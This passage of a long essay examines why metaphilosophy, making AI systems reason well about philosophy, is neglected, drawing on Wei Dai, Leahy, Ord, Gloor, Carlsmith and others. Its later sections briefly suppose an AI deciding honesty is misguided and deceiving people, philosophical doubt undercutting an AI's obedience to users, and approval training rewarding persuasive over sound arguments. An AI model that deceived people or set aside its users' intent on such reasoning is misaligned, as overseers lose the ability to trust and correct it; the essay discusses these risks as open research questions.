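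Dai had formed a similar impression from the academic literature on decision theory and on reasoning about one's own place in the world, where most authors didn't seem to try very hard to find flaws in their own ideas. He came to metaphilosophy partly because he was dissatisfied with his own solutions. If journals reward philosophers for defending a position, fewer of them will feel that dissatisfaction or admit to it in print.

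Tenured professors don't need a grant to think about philosophy. Some academic metaphilosophers have spent a decade on what makes a philosophical argument good, but almost none have tried to apply their answers to AI. Dai has also worked without an employer, and other people who made money in technology and worry about AI could do the same. If the need for an income were the main obstacle, we would expect more of these people to have taken up the subject. Most of the professors may not have heard of it, as Ord says. He thinks those who have heard of it stay away partly because they aren't convinced these are the best problems for them to work on, and more money would not change that judgement.

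### Reputation and status

A secure income also doesn't protect people from looking foolish when they advocate metaphilosophy. When Leahy wrote that doing so uses up "weirdness points", Dai asked whether he had ever raised the subject and had it backfire. Leahy said that such topics seem utterly alien to people just outside the effective altruism and rationality communities. He imagined telling a politician worried about unemployment that trillions of simulated souls might suffer unless future superintelligences reason correctly about alien gods.

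He admitted that he was exaggerating, and he didn't describe a real conversation that had gone wrong. An advocate could instead tell the same politician that millions of people now ask AI systems for advice on questions that experts dispute, and that there is no good way to check it. Leahy also thinks that people's instinctive distrust of very abstract arguments is often well calibrated. If so, part of the reputational harm reflects sensible doubt about the work, and advocates should take that doubt seriously.

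Dai has since proposed a deeper explanation in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), which lists flaws that he thinks make humans unready to build extremely powerful technology. One is that human morality works in practice as a kind of status game, which in most places "actively disvalues" careful strategy and philosophy. Another is that people care a great deal about power and rank but hardly ever mention this when they discuss AI safety or how to do good. On this account, people look good by joining a cause and showing commitment, and someone who asks whether the cause rests on a mistake can seem disloyal.

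Ord replied that he was very sympathetic to Dai's position but not fully convinced. He wasn't sure, for example, how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. The status explanation is also hard to test, because people seek status in every field, including the crowded ones, so the explanation depends on which work earns it. The philosophers Ord, Carlsmith and William MacAskill are among the most respected people in effective altruism, so that community does admire some careful philosophy, though perhaps only philosophy that supports a recommendation.

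If status does keep people away, their absence is very weak evidence about whether the work is worth doing. Dai wonders why effective altruists don't deliberately use the desire for status to do more good, though he suspects talking openly about status would make people less altruistic.

### What happened when money was on offer

Few funders have offered money for anything close to metaphilosophy. In 2024, AI Impacts ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes. The competition drew serious writing on the subject for a modest reward, including Ruthenis's essay. There is little public evidence that it led anyone to take up metaphilosophy full-time, but this reflects the size of the offer more than the entrants, since the prize fund would not have paid one researcher for a year.

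Other offers have been similarly small. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes grants of $1,000 to $10,000, with access to thinkers in philosophy and AI and 90 days to build a prototype. Its *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* describes a later round, in which the institute chose some winners from pitches by people who had attended an Oxford seminar on philosophy and AI. ValuesLab's *Student Research Fellowship at the Intersection of AI, Values, and Philosophy* gives students $2,500 for a semester of almost any research in that area. These grants can help students find out whether they enjoy the work, but they can't support a career.

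Asking philosophers for help without paying them has achieved even less. In 2019 Dai published a list of problems in AI alignment that philosophers might help solve. Six years later, a few philosophers had told him the list was helpful or that they might work on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete results.

Nobody has yet tested whether a proper salary would bring people into metaphilosophy. A funder could try it by advertising five five-year posts. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost $5 million, an eighth of what Open Philanthropy set aside for its 2025 call. If able philosophers applied, and kept working on the subject when they had the chance to leave, then money had been a large part of the problem. If the funder advertised widely and good candidates still preferred other work, it could ask them why, and it would have spent very little.

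## The suspicion that the problem has no solution

A candidate might turn down one of those five posts because she thinks nobody can solve metaphilosophy. This suspicion takes at least four forms. Leahy thinks there may be no correct way to do philosophy. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks many philosophical questions have answers that human minds can't reach. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, doubts that "philosophy" is a single thing that could have a general solution. Lukas Gloor, who has written at length against moral realism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them), thinks Dai mistakes choices for unanswered questions and so overestimates how hard the problem is.

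These two views can't both be true, because a correct method can't be beyond our reach if none exists. Suppose someone gives Leahy's view a 40 percent chance and McGinn's a 30 percent chance. That leaves a 30 percent chance that a correct method exists and humans can find it, so the ninetyfold advantage of joining a field of 5 would still be 27-fold. A sceptic who switches between the two views mid-argument can easily conclude that the whole project is hopeless.

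### What philosophers agree about

The extent of disagreement among philosophers gives some support to all of these suspicions. In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, invited 7,685 philosophers, about four-fifths of them in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the percentage who accept or lean towards each answer, and the rest mostly chose "other".

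| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 80% | Idealism, 7% |
| Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism, 62% | Anti-realism, 26% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes, 39% | One box, 31% |
| Do you survive a teletransporter that rebuilds you from new matter? | No, 40% | Yes, 35% |

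The last question is close to the one facing customers of the brain-copying company, and no answer to it has majority support. Philosophers also disagree about their methods, which matters more for metaphilosophy. About half accept intuition-based philosophy as one of the most useful or important methods, and 29 percent reject it. Thirty-three percent accept experimental philosophy, which uses the methods of psychology to study people's intuitions, and 36 percent reject it.

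The survey probably makes philosophy look more divided than it is, since such surveys are more likely to include contested questions than settled ones. Only 4 percent of respondents think philosophers have made no progress, while 47 percent think they have made a little and 42 percent a lot.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers takes some progress as obvious and asks why there isn't more. He argues that philosophers have not shown "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, such as whether we have free will. Convergence here means an increase in agreement over a period, and it counts as large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their own big questions in the same period. He looks at questions that were big at the start of the period, because people tend to stop calling a question big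 once they agree on the answer.

For mathematics, Chalmers uses the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900, of which mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. He compares these with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of them and come close on almost none. Chalmers also answers the objection that philosophy loses its solved problems to new sciences. He argues that if we start counting in 1809 or 1909, after physics had left philosophy, the fields that left later (psychology, logic, linguistics and economics) took too small a share of the big questions to close the gap between philosophy and mathematics.

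Laplace's rule of succession can turn this contrast into rough odds. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it gives the next attempt a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Ten solutions to 23 problems give a new Hilbert-like problem a 44 percent chance over about a century. If we count ten big questions in philosophy and no successes, a new one has a chance of 1/12, or 8 percent. A typical big philosophical question is therefore about five times less tractable than a typical Hilbert problem, which is a serious handicap but much smaller than ninetyfold. However, the rule assumes that the questions in each group are alike, and far more than a dozen people worked on the philosophical ones. An 8 percent chance per century also gives little reassurance to someone who expects advanced AI within a decade.

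The philosopher Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, illustrates his kind of argument with questions that philosophers answered and then forgot. In the 1960s, philosophers of history wondered how one historical event could cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others then developed accounts of causation that connect it less directly to laws, and the puzzle went away. Philosophers still write about causation, so an outsider who sees the same topic decade after decade concludes that they have made no progress.

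Stoljar's examples are compatible with Chalmers's thesis. Chalmers lists smaller questions on which philosophers have converged, and notes that philosophers are especially good at agreeing that a particular theory is false. The examples are evidence against the suspicion that philosophers never make progress. They give less reason to think that philosophers could achieve the goal Dai once described, a theory of deliberation so convincing that everyone accepts it, because that would be large collective convergence on a very big question.

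### When the specialists agree

Philosophers who specialise in a question sometimes agree about it much more than the profession does. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis of the survey, 73 percent of the 48 decision theorists who answered would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21 percent would take one. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* argues that research communities can answer big questions that still divide the profession. If so, decision theorists may already have answered Newcomb's problem.

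Dai draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he cites the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as evidence that people often can't recognise good philosophy. If he is right about Newcomb's problem, the specialists have converged on a mistake. If they are right, Dai has spent decades developing a rival to the correct theory. (Two-boxers may also be more likely to become decision theorists in the first place.)

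Agreement is evidence of truth only under certain conditions. *What Philosophical Consensus Can Tell Us About Philosophical Progress* discusses a defence of consensus that uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 philosophers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each philosopher's chance to 45 percent, the majority will be right only 16 percent of the time. Polling more philosophers makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second, and an outside observer can't tell the two cases apart.

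### If there is no correct way to do philosophy

Leahy says it seems plausible that people make up their philosophical methods from their prior beliefs and surroundings, and that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. He also allows that there may be something deep to find, as there was with computation. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in very different ways, yet their definitions covered exactly the same functions. If people who started from different assumptions arrived at equivalent theories of good philosophical reasoning, that would be strong evidence against Leahy's suspicion.

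Another commenter on Dai's post applies the suspicion to AI. Intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so someone who builds a powerful mind without a way to give it particular goals will probably get goals they don't want. The commenter suggests that a mind's starting probabilities and decision theory may vary just as freely. If so, two equally intelligent AI systems could study the same evidence and still reach different philosophical conclusions, with no neutral way to decide between them. A third commenter expects less divergence because some concepts are so simple and widely useful that most capable minds will arrive at them, though this wouldn't prove that the concepts are objectively correct.

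Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The remaining doubt is partly about whether ideal philosophers would converge, since the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. But if good philosophy required only consistency, it would be hard to explain how people know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe.

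Dai told Leahy that there might well be no correct metaphilosophy, and that he wished more people were studying that possibility. In a later online discussion, he said that humans nevertheless seem to have some general, poorly understood method that has let them make slow progress on many kinds of problem, including some so confusing that at first people could hardly say what they were asking. This record would be surprising if philosophers were only making things up.

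A sceptic can reply that any path looks like progress to the people at the end of it, because they judge earlier ideas by standards they acquired along the way. This is a good reply for moral beliefs, since our ancestors might have thought that we had gone wrong. It is less convincing for probability theory, because our ancestors also gambled and would have noticed that gamblers who used the theory won more money.

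### Undecided or uncertain

Gloor agrees with Dai that AI could worsen or exploit people's weaknesses in philosophy, and that more people should work on this. He disagrees with Dai about how hard metaphilosophy is. He guesses that Dai confuses uncertainty about a question that has an objective answer with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two can feel the same but call for different responses. A diner who doesn't know whether the soup contains nuts should ask the waiter. If she knows everything about the soup and the salad and still can't choose, more information won't help, and she has to pick one.

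On this view, philosophers should describe the options clearly and then let people choose. Gloor contrasts his approach with a style of philosophy, often associated with Oxford, that relies on notions such as objective reasons, which he thinks will always remain obscure. He regards the two as different games and says we have to pick one. He thinks almost all prominent alignment researchers in the effective altruism community share his approach, so he would expect to be satisfied with the philosophy of an AI system trained on their judgements, provided they had solved alignment ambitiously and comprehensively.

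We can test this on brain copying. Suppose a customer knows exactly what the scanner will do to her brain and what the copy will remember, and still hesitates. Gloor might say that she is undecided about what to care about. But if there is a fact about whether she will have any experiences after the scan, she is uncertain about that fact, and treating the question as a matter of taste could kill her. Mistaking a matter of taste for a question of fact is less serious for a healthy customer, who would only wait longer than she needed to, though a dying one might not have the time.

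To use Gloor's distinction, we need a way to tell which situation we are in, and philosophers disagree about that too. In the PhilPapers survey, moral realists outnumber anti-realists by more than two to one. Gloor could be right and the majority confused, but somebody would have to show this, which would be a contribution to metaphilosophy.

If he is right, an informed person who cared only about impact would rightly see little need for a large research programme, because most of the remaining work would be choosing. Whose choice should count would still be an open question, since a moral realist would presumably not be satisfied with an AI system trained on the judgements of anti-realists.

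### A choice that people can't delegate

Another commenter turns Leahy's suspicion into an argument for metaphilosophy. If philosophical methods have no right answers, AI systems can't find them for us. People will have to work out which methods they endorse before they hand decisions to agents smarter than themselves, so the work is urgent. The commenter doesn't think mainstream research on intent alignment covers this work. One could define intent alignment broadly enough to include it, but then people might use the broad definition to justify research that fits only the narrow one.

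An AI system could approach philosophical questions in either of two ways. It could rely on intuitions about particular cases and drop any principle that conflicts with too many of them, or it could rely on simple principles and dismiss conflicting intuitions as accidents of evolution. If it used the first method to decide which is better, it would reject the principles because some of their consequences seem monstrous, and if it used the second, it would reject the intuitions because of where they came from. Either way, it would favour the method it was already using. If one of the methods is correct, a more intelligent system might find an argument that settles the matter. If neither is, more intelligence won't help, and the system will use whichever method its training happened to favour, which means its developers will have chosen for everyone, perhaps without realising it.

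People might instead ask the system to predict which method they would choose after long reflection. But they would first have to specify the reflection, including how long it should last and whose arguments they should hear, and the prediction could depend on these details. They can still delegate much of the work, such as listing the methods and showing where each one leads. They can also put off the main decision if the AI systems do nothing irreversible in the meantime. The argument therefore shows only that people have to make some choice themselves, not that they have to finish a theory of philosophy before they use advanced AI.

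People could care a great deal about how an AI system reasons on their behalf even if no standard outside them made one way of reasoning right. Leahy's comparison with preferences helps explain why. He thinks no preferences are correct, but most people would object strongly if someone replaced theirs.

Leahy replied that this position was not unreasonable. He thought the best way to make such a choice would be to improve global coordination and collective reasoning. Both take time, so for now he would rather work on gaining more time. He may be right that this comes first, but some people can prepare for the choice while others work on gaining time.

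If Leahy's suspicion is correct, searching for the one true theory of philosophical reasoning has little value, and an informed person would avoid it. They might still study which methods people could adopt and how a divided society could choose among them. Hardly anyone in AI safety studies these questions either, and Leahy's suspicion is no reason to neglect them. The people best suited to this work may be political theorists rather than decision theorists.

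### If the answer is beyond us

McGinn holds that some problems have ordinary answers that humans can't understand because of how our minds work. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and we can grasp things that a monkey can't, so it would be surprising if we could understand everything. In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), he argues that we understand things by breaking them into parts and learning how the parts combine. This works well in physics but fails for consciousness and free will, which is why philosophers keep repeating the same debates about them without making progress.

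His view would explain the disagreement in the PhilPapers survey, but so would Leahy's, and so would the hypothesis that philosophy is slow. After a century, a problem that will take 300 years to solve looks the same as one that humans will never solve. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and for most of that time a pessimist could have said the proof was beyond human ability.

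McGinn's theory is itself metaphilosophy, since it explains why philosophical questions are hard. If it is true, a human has discovered something important about the nature of philosophy. Developers could also use it, because they would know not to treat human opinion about consciousness as an answer key, however many philosophers shared it.

McGinn's theory is about the limits of human minds, and an AI system might not share those limits. But if it doesn't, people might be unable to check its answers. The notes to a 2026 Forethought podcast episode include the question of whether we could tell if an AI system were superhuman at philosophy. They also mention the danger that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. On McGinn's view, the correct answers would probably seem very weird to us, if we could understand them at all.

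An informed person who was confident that humans could not develop a full theory of philosophical reasoning would not spend her career looking for one. She could reasonably work instead on what humans should do when a system gives philosophical advice they can't understand, which would be a more pressing problem if she were right.

### If philosophy is not one kind of thing

Kosoy would start from the theory of agents. With a good mathematical theory of how agents learn and decide, researchers could build models of agents that think about philosophical questions, and each model would address a special case of metaphilosophy. One agent might work out a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. Another might try to state its values explicitly, which Kosoy describes as translating knowledge from an opaque internal language into one that others can observe. She isn't sure there will ever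 be a more general theory. The areas that people call philosophy all lack agreed criteria of success, but she thinks they may lack them for unrelated reasons.

She accepts that people who work on the theory of agents need some standard for judging philosophical answers. Her informal standard is that an answer is good if it seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection, including on special cases and any relevant evidence. She doesn't think the standard has to be very rigorous, because someone who tried to solve metaphilosophy first would also need a standard for judging the solution.

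This is a fair objection to finishing metaphilosophy before doing any philosophy. Another commenter thinks people can improve their standards and their theories together, as programmers use an old version of a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) to build the next one. But a further commenter objects that intuitions vary, so a standard that relies on them won't get philosophers to agree. Each answer to Newcomb's problem, for example, seems intuitive, consistent and simple to the people who hold it.

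Ruthenis, by contrast, thinks there is something general to study. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom*, he hopes that researchers can formalise the procedures people use to divide a subject into useful concepts, as chemists divide chemistry into atoms, molecules and reactions.

Even if Kosoy is right, general methods could still be useful. Infections have little in common with broken bones, and nobody expects one cure for both, but doctors can use randomised trials to test treatments for either. A way to find hidden assumptions in an argument could likewise help in both ethics and decision theory, whether or not the two subjects have a common nature.

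Kosoy's claim therefore isn't evidence that the problem has low value. An informed person who accepted the claim would study the same questions under another name, so a count of metaphilosophers would not include them.

### If philosophy is an ordinary science

If Timothy Williamson is right about philosophy, we may not need a special theory of it. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, describes his view. He considers philosophy a science but, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics, for instance, may be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. He also denies that philosophers mainly study words or concepts. In his view, they study knowledge itself, as ornithologists study birds and not the word "bird". He thinks philosophy advances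 through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre.

Williamson usually takes the supposed differences between philosophy and science one at a time. He argues that each one rests on a wrong description of philosophy or of science, or is too slight to matter.

The post makes the case that if AI systems can automate the other sciences, they can automate philosophy too, because the methods overlap and, if progress is incremental, many copies of a system can work on small problems at once. Developers would then get AI philosophical competence with little or no extra work. The post's author wants this view to be considered but thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

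In the discussion, Dai's side asks why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand it so much less well than science or mathematics. Scientists have Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for making predictions that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Mathematicians have logic and set theory. These accounts are far from perfect, but philosophers have nothing close to them.

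Someone on Williamson's side could answer that the formal accounts came late. Mathematicians proved theorems for over two thousand years before anyone wrote down axioms for set theory, and Ray Solomonoff published his rule in the 1960s, long after Newton and Darwin. A science can evidently do very well without a theory of itself. AI systems may not need one either, since language models learn a lot of mathematics from worked examples and problems with known answers.

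But most of philosophy lacks known answers. One commenter on the post says that if anything distinguishes philosophy, it is how easily people get stuck in a wrong answer. Another points out that mathematicians can agree on a definition and move on, and that nobody would get far in geometry while still arguing about what points and lines are. Philosophers have to use categories even while asking how people form them. Williamson could reply that this is a difference of degree, since scientists also revise their concepts, but a difference of degree could still matter. If AI systems made science ten times faster and philosophy five times faster, after ten years scientists would have made a century's worth of progress and philosophers half a century's.

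If Williamson is right and AI systems improve at philosophy as fast as they do at science, a special theory of philosophy has little value, because developers will get the benefit without it. An informed person would then work on something else. But that decision would rest on a prediction about AI systems, and Williamson's arguments about how human philosophers work support it only indirectly.

### Less than a full solution

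Several of these objections are much stronger against a complete theory than against partial progress. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post argues that nobody can solve metaphilosophy, partly because of the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Despite this result, programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and they have useful tools that do this automatically for many programs.

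Leahy makes a similar point about philosophical methods, comparing good philosophy to good algorithms for training neural networks. He assumes that no single algorithm is best for every network, but some clearly work better than others on the problems people care about. Someone can therefore doubt that there is a correct metaphilosophy and still try to improve how people and machines do philosophy.

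Dai's aims vary in ambition. In the later discussion, he described metaphilosophy as including trying to find out what philosophical problems have in common, to formalise some part of philosophy, and to understand everything humans are doing, or should be doing, when they solve problems in general. He accepts that a fully general method may not exist. If it doesn't, people might still find an explicit method for one class of problems, or at least learn more about the method they already use.

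Negative results may be the most promising place to start, because philosophers have done well at agreeing that particular theories are false. The program that can never question its starting probabilities is an example. We can show that this is a flaw without knowing which probabilities are correct, and developers can avoid building similar systems. Researchers could look for other ways of reasoning that make some kind of mistake impossible to correct.

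Researchers could also try to build systems that distinguish a settled question from a disputed one, and a disputed question from a matter of choice. Such a system would make some errors, because the boundaries between these categories are disputed. But if it miscategorized brain copying one time in five, four in five customers would still get a warning they wouldn't otherwise have had.

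## The belief that the work can wait or be left to AI systems

Someone can think that metaphilosophy matters and that people could make progress on it, but still see no need for anyone to start now. Survival may have to come first, or AI systems may soon do the work better than people can. Several commenters on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* reason this way, as do at least two of the four AI safety researchers whose positions Dai describes there.

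### Four researchers with other plans

Dai knows the four mostly from private conversations and calls them Persons A to D. Person A thinks the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) will probably get far ahead of its rivals. In Person A's view, if this AGI is aligned, it can quickly find a way to run human minds on computers and then leave philosophical questions to these uploads.

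The plan is attractive because uploads could think fast. A thousand of them running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 years of thinking in one year, and a line of thought that takes a person 50 years would take six months. That would be plenty even if Dai is right that metaphilosophy needs several decades. But the leading developer would have to stay ahead long enough and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. The uploads would also start with the disagreements they had as people. And one of the questions Person A wanted to leave to the uploads can't wait for them if scanning destroys the brain, because somebody has to decide whether the first volunteers will survive it.

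Person B has the unpublished idea mentioned earlier and doesn't expect it to be very hard to ensure that AI systems are philosophically competent. Person C keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other safety problems. Person D thinks metaphilosophy is important and too neglected, but they are better suited to working on intent alignment.

All four can accept that philosophical errors might ruin the future. Only A's and B's beliefs would give other people a reason to stay away, since C's habits and D's talents don't affect what a philosopher should do. Dai found the overall picture "pretty far from 'humanity has got this handled.'"

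### Survival first

Leahy wrote in 2023 that any path to a really good future through metaphilosophy has to pass through "don't go extinct in 5 years". He would like to live in a world where the main obstacle was a lack of good philosophical theories, but he thought we were so far from that world that metaphilosophy deserved only late nights and weekends. He preferred to campaign for regulation, such as a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, which would also give philosophers more time.

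Dai replied that extinction isn't the worst outcome. From a selfish point of view, he is a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in some narrow technical sense, though he is less sure how an impartial person should compare the two. Leahy considers futures of extreme suffering very unlikely.

Dai also asked what would happen if campaigners used the usual warnings about AI deception to win a pause. For example, governments might ban larger training runs until developers can show that their models don't deceive anyone. If researchers found a solution four years later, or something that looked enough like one to convince governments, the ban would end, even if metaphilosophers needed 30 years. Leahy accepted that such a pause wouldn't be a full solution, but thought it would still gain a useful amount of time.

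Campaigners could ask for a pause that also lasts until AI systems are philosophically competent. They would then have to explain what that means and how to check it, which would require at least some metaphilosophy before the pause began. Dai now thinks that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, people probably can't reduce all the risks other than AI takeover to an acceptable level.

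Ord defends a similar order over a much longer period. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says humanity should deal with current dangers and build good defences against future ones before thinking things through, ideally for thousands of years. Humanity would put off superintelligence and use narrower tools, such as programs that prove theorems. Dai doubts that people can make themselves secure first. He thinks that while they are still so flawed, they could lead the process astray or end it early out of collective overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

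A ten-year delay in starting metaphilosophy would matter little if humanity had a thousand years to think, but it would leave no time for the work if superintelligence arrived in ten years. The case for waiting is therefore most convincing to people who expect a long pause, and Leahy thought even a short one would be hard to get.

He also warned that before anyone builds AGI, weaker systems could intensify propaganda until nearly everyone is "functionally insane". An aligned AGI might then be neither able nor willing to undo the damage, because it would serve people who could no longer judge what they wanted.

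### Leaving it to an aligned AI

One commenter asks whether all of Dai's concerns are just part of intent alignment. Suppose a user tells an AI system to maximise ethical goodness. If the system produces plans that merely sound good to her, or acts on a crude first guess about what she meant, it isn't doing what she intended, so it is misaligned. An aligned system that was bad at philosophy would try hard to improve so that it could understand her request. In the meantime, it would keep options open so that a wrong first guess would do little harm. The commenter thinks any system capable of groundbreaking science could think of both precautions, and that people could tell it to take them if it didn't.

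If this is right, hundreds of researchers are already working on the problem under another name. But the argument assumes that the user meant something definite. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, a post written partly in response to Dai, gives the example of letting every person vote on which ethical system to adopt. People's answers may depend on how the question is worded, and somebody has to decide who counts as a person and which voting system to use. An AI system could look for its user's opinion on these matters, but most users don't have one. The system would then have to extend the user's views to questions she had never considered, and there is more than one way to do that.

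In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, published in January 2026, Carlsmith considers an AI system that wants to avoid manipulating people and can predict how they will respond to whatever it does. Such a system might wonder whether it may use emotional appeals to get a user to stop smoking. Asking her may not help, because she might say yes if it first mentions lung cancer and no if it first mentions her right to run her own life. If the system knows this before it asks, it determines her answer by choosing how to ask.

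Keeping options open also requires philosophical judgement. An engineer can tell that a deleted file is gone, but people disagree about whether anything is lost when a scanner destroys a brain and a copy wakes up. A system that adopted the customers' view that nothing is lost would not classify the procedure as closing an option.

Philosophical competence might even conflict with obedience. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a good alignment researcher today, human or AI, should be uncertain about the nature of values, because the arguments for every theory of values are flawed or inconclusive. Some plausible theories are incompatible with complete alignment to human values or intent, so a system that gives them any credence can't be sure it ought to do what its users want.

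A developer could reply that civil servants often carry out policies they doubt, and that an AI system could do the same. The system's obedience would then come from its training rather than its own reasoning. The developer would be relying on that training to hold as the system became much better at philosophy, and it might not. Carlsmith mentions that an AI system committed to honesty might reflect further, decide that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and start deceiving people.

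### Competence as a by-product

Other commenters expect capable systems to become good at philosophy without special effort. The commenter who thinks most minds will arrive at the same simple and useful concepts calls these concepts "spotlighted" and extends the idea to philosophy itself. The commenter argues that noticing patterns that recur across many kinds of mind, and reasoning about them correctly, is useful too, so the ability should be common. Some exotic and very powerful minds may never develop it, but the commenter doubts that the systems people actually build will struggle to do so.

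Another commenter thinks a sufficiently general AI would be good at philosophy because sorting out its own concepts would help it with everything else. The commenter sees the danger in powerful but narrow systems with part of their reasoning fixed in advance, such as one that can only update its starting probabilities. Evolution produced animals with general abilities first and raised their intelligence slowly, whereas the first successful AI systems were highly specialised. The worry about narrow systems was natural in 2023, but the spread of general-purpose language models has since made it less pressing.

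Another commenter sees philosophy as the process by which messy, inconsistent minds become more coherent. On this view, developers wouldn't need to write a program for philosophy if they could build systems that are messy in the ways people are and let them become more coherent on their own. They would still have to know which kinds of messiness matter.

Carlsmith also expects the ability to arrive by default, at least eventually, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at working out how they would extend their ethics to a new case. He is more worried about whether the system would be disposed to reason that way. He sees philosophy as central to how people apply their concepts in unfamiliar situations. For example, there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to the use of pigs in medical experiments, yet people may care a great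 deal that AI systems extend it in a way they would endorse. The convergence argument gives little reason to expect this, since capable minds might all discover probability theory without sharing the human idea of what counts as honest.

When a commenter asked in 2023 whether language models would be worse at philosophy than at other tasks, Dai said he wasn't sure but thought it very risky to assume they would be good at it. If people often can't recognise good philosophy, they won't know how to get it out of a model that has learned it, or even which philosophers to ask the model to imitate. Further training on human approval could then replace good arguments with persuasive ones.

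An example shows how this could go unnoticed. Suppose half of a model's philosophical arguments are sound, and human raters approve 90 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the unsound ones. The raters then approve half of all the arguments, and 90 percent of those they approve are sound. Developers train the model for approval until raters also approve 90 percent of its unsound arguments. The overall approval rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, which looks like progress, but only half of the approved arguments are now sound.

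Dai also thinks philosophy may be intrinsically harder for machine learning than science, for the reasons he gave in 2019, or that one particular design may have trouble with it. People might never notice the problem, because the system would be good at producing arguments that look right to them, or they might notice only after building it. Someone would then have to tell the investors that their money was lost because society didn't want philosophy to fall behind everything else.

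### How good current models are

In its interview with Dai, Forethought asked whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the leading models must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The evidence on how well these models do philosophy is mostly impressionistic. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, ranks current models between most undergraduates and doctoral students, and the notes to Rob Wiblin's 80,000 Hours interview with MacAskill mention "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy".

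A model's usefulness to philosophers is weak evidence that it could work alone. A philosopher who asks a model for ten objections to her argument can discard eight bad ones and still benefit from the other two. If nobody checked the list, the bad objections would be given the same weight as the good ones.

The gap between models' ability in philosophy and their ability in mathematics and coding is also hard to measure, because a mark for a philosophy essay partly reflects the examiner's taste. If a model scored 90 percent on a mathematics exam and 70 percent on a philosophy exam, the 20-point difference wouldn't show how much worse the model is at philosophy. Comparing the model's rank among human graduates in each subject would be fairer, but in philosophy the rank would still measure only how well the model argues.

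Bentham's Bulldog, an optimist about AI philosophy, expects later models to resemble extremely sharp philosophers, better than the best humans at raising objections and stating claims precisely, but with no new way to settle questions. Bentham's Bulldog intends this as a lower bound on how good AI philosophy could get. Models at that level would give society sensible and reflective decision-makers but leave most of Dai's problem unsolved. Bentham's Bulldog thinks society would probably still lose most of the future's expected value, since philosophers are nowhere near agreement on the questions that matter.

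An AI system might also need to be conscious to understand some things, such as why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a system that isn't conscious could learn the relevant intuitions from human writing, and that if it couldn't, people should build conscious AI systems to do the moral reflection. But developers would have to know which systems were conscious, which is one of the problems they would want the systems to solve.

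### Recognising philosophy better than our own

If a future model were better at philosophy than anyone alive, people would have to find this out before they could safely rely on it. Bentham's Bulldog is fairly hopeful that they could, because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, many readers can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was exceptionally good without being able to match him.

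This suggests what Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to produce systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could run several ladders and trust the conclusions that the ladders converge on.

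Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. One difficulty is that each round can pass on bias along with skill. If the original graders unconsciously mark down arguments with strange conclusions, the systems they select will do the same, and so will the systems selected after them. Separate series of evaluations that all started with analytic philosophers could converge because they shared that bias.

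Dai would also dispute the starting point. A chess amateur knows that a grandmaster is better because the grandmaster wins, but Parfit's reputation depends on the judgement of other philosophers, and Dai thinks many of them get Newcomb's problem wrong. If he is right about how often people fail to recognise good philosophy, the starting point might be unreliable.

Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, is to choose an AI system by how well it does on questions whose answers can be checked. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. Developers would see which system did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask that system the questions whose answers nobody can check.

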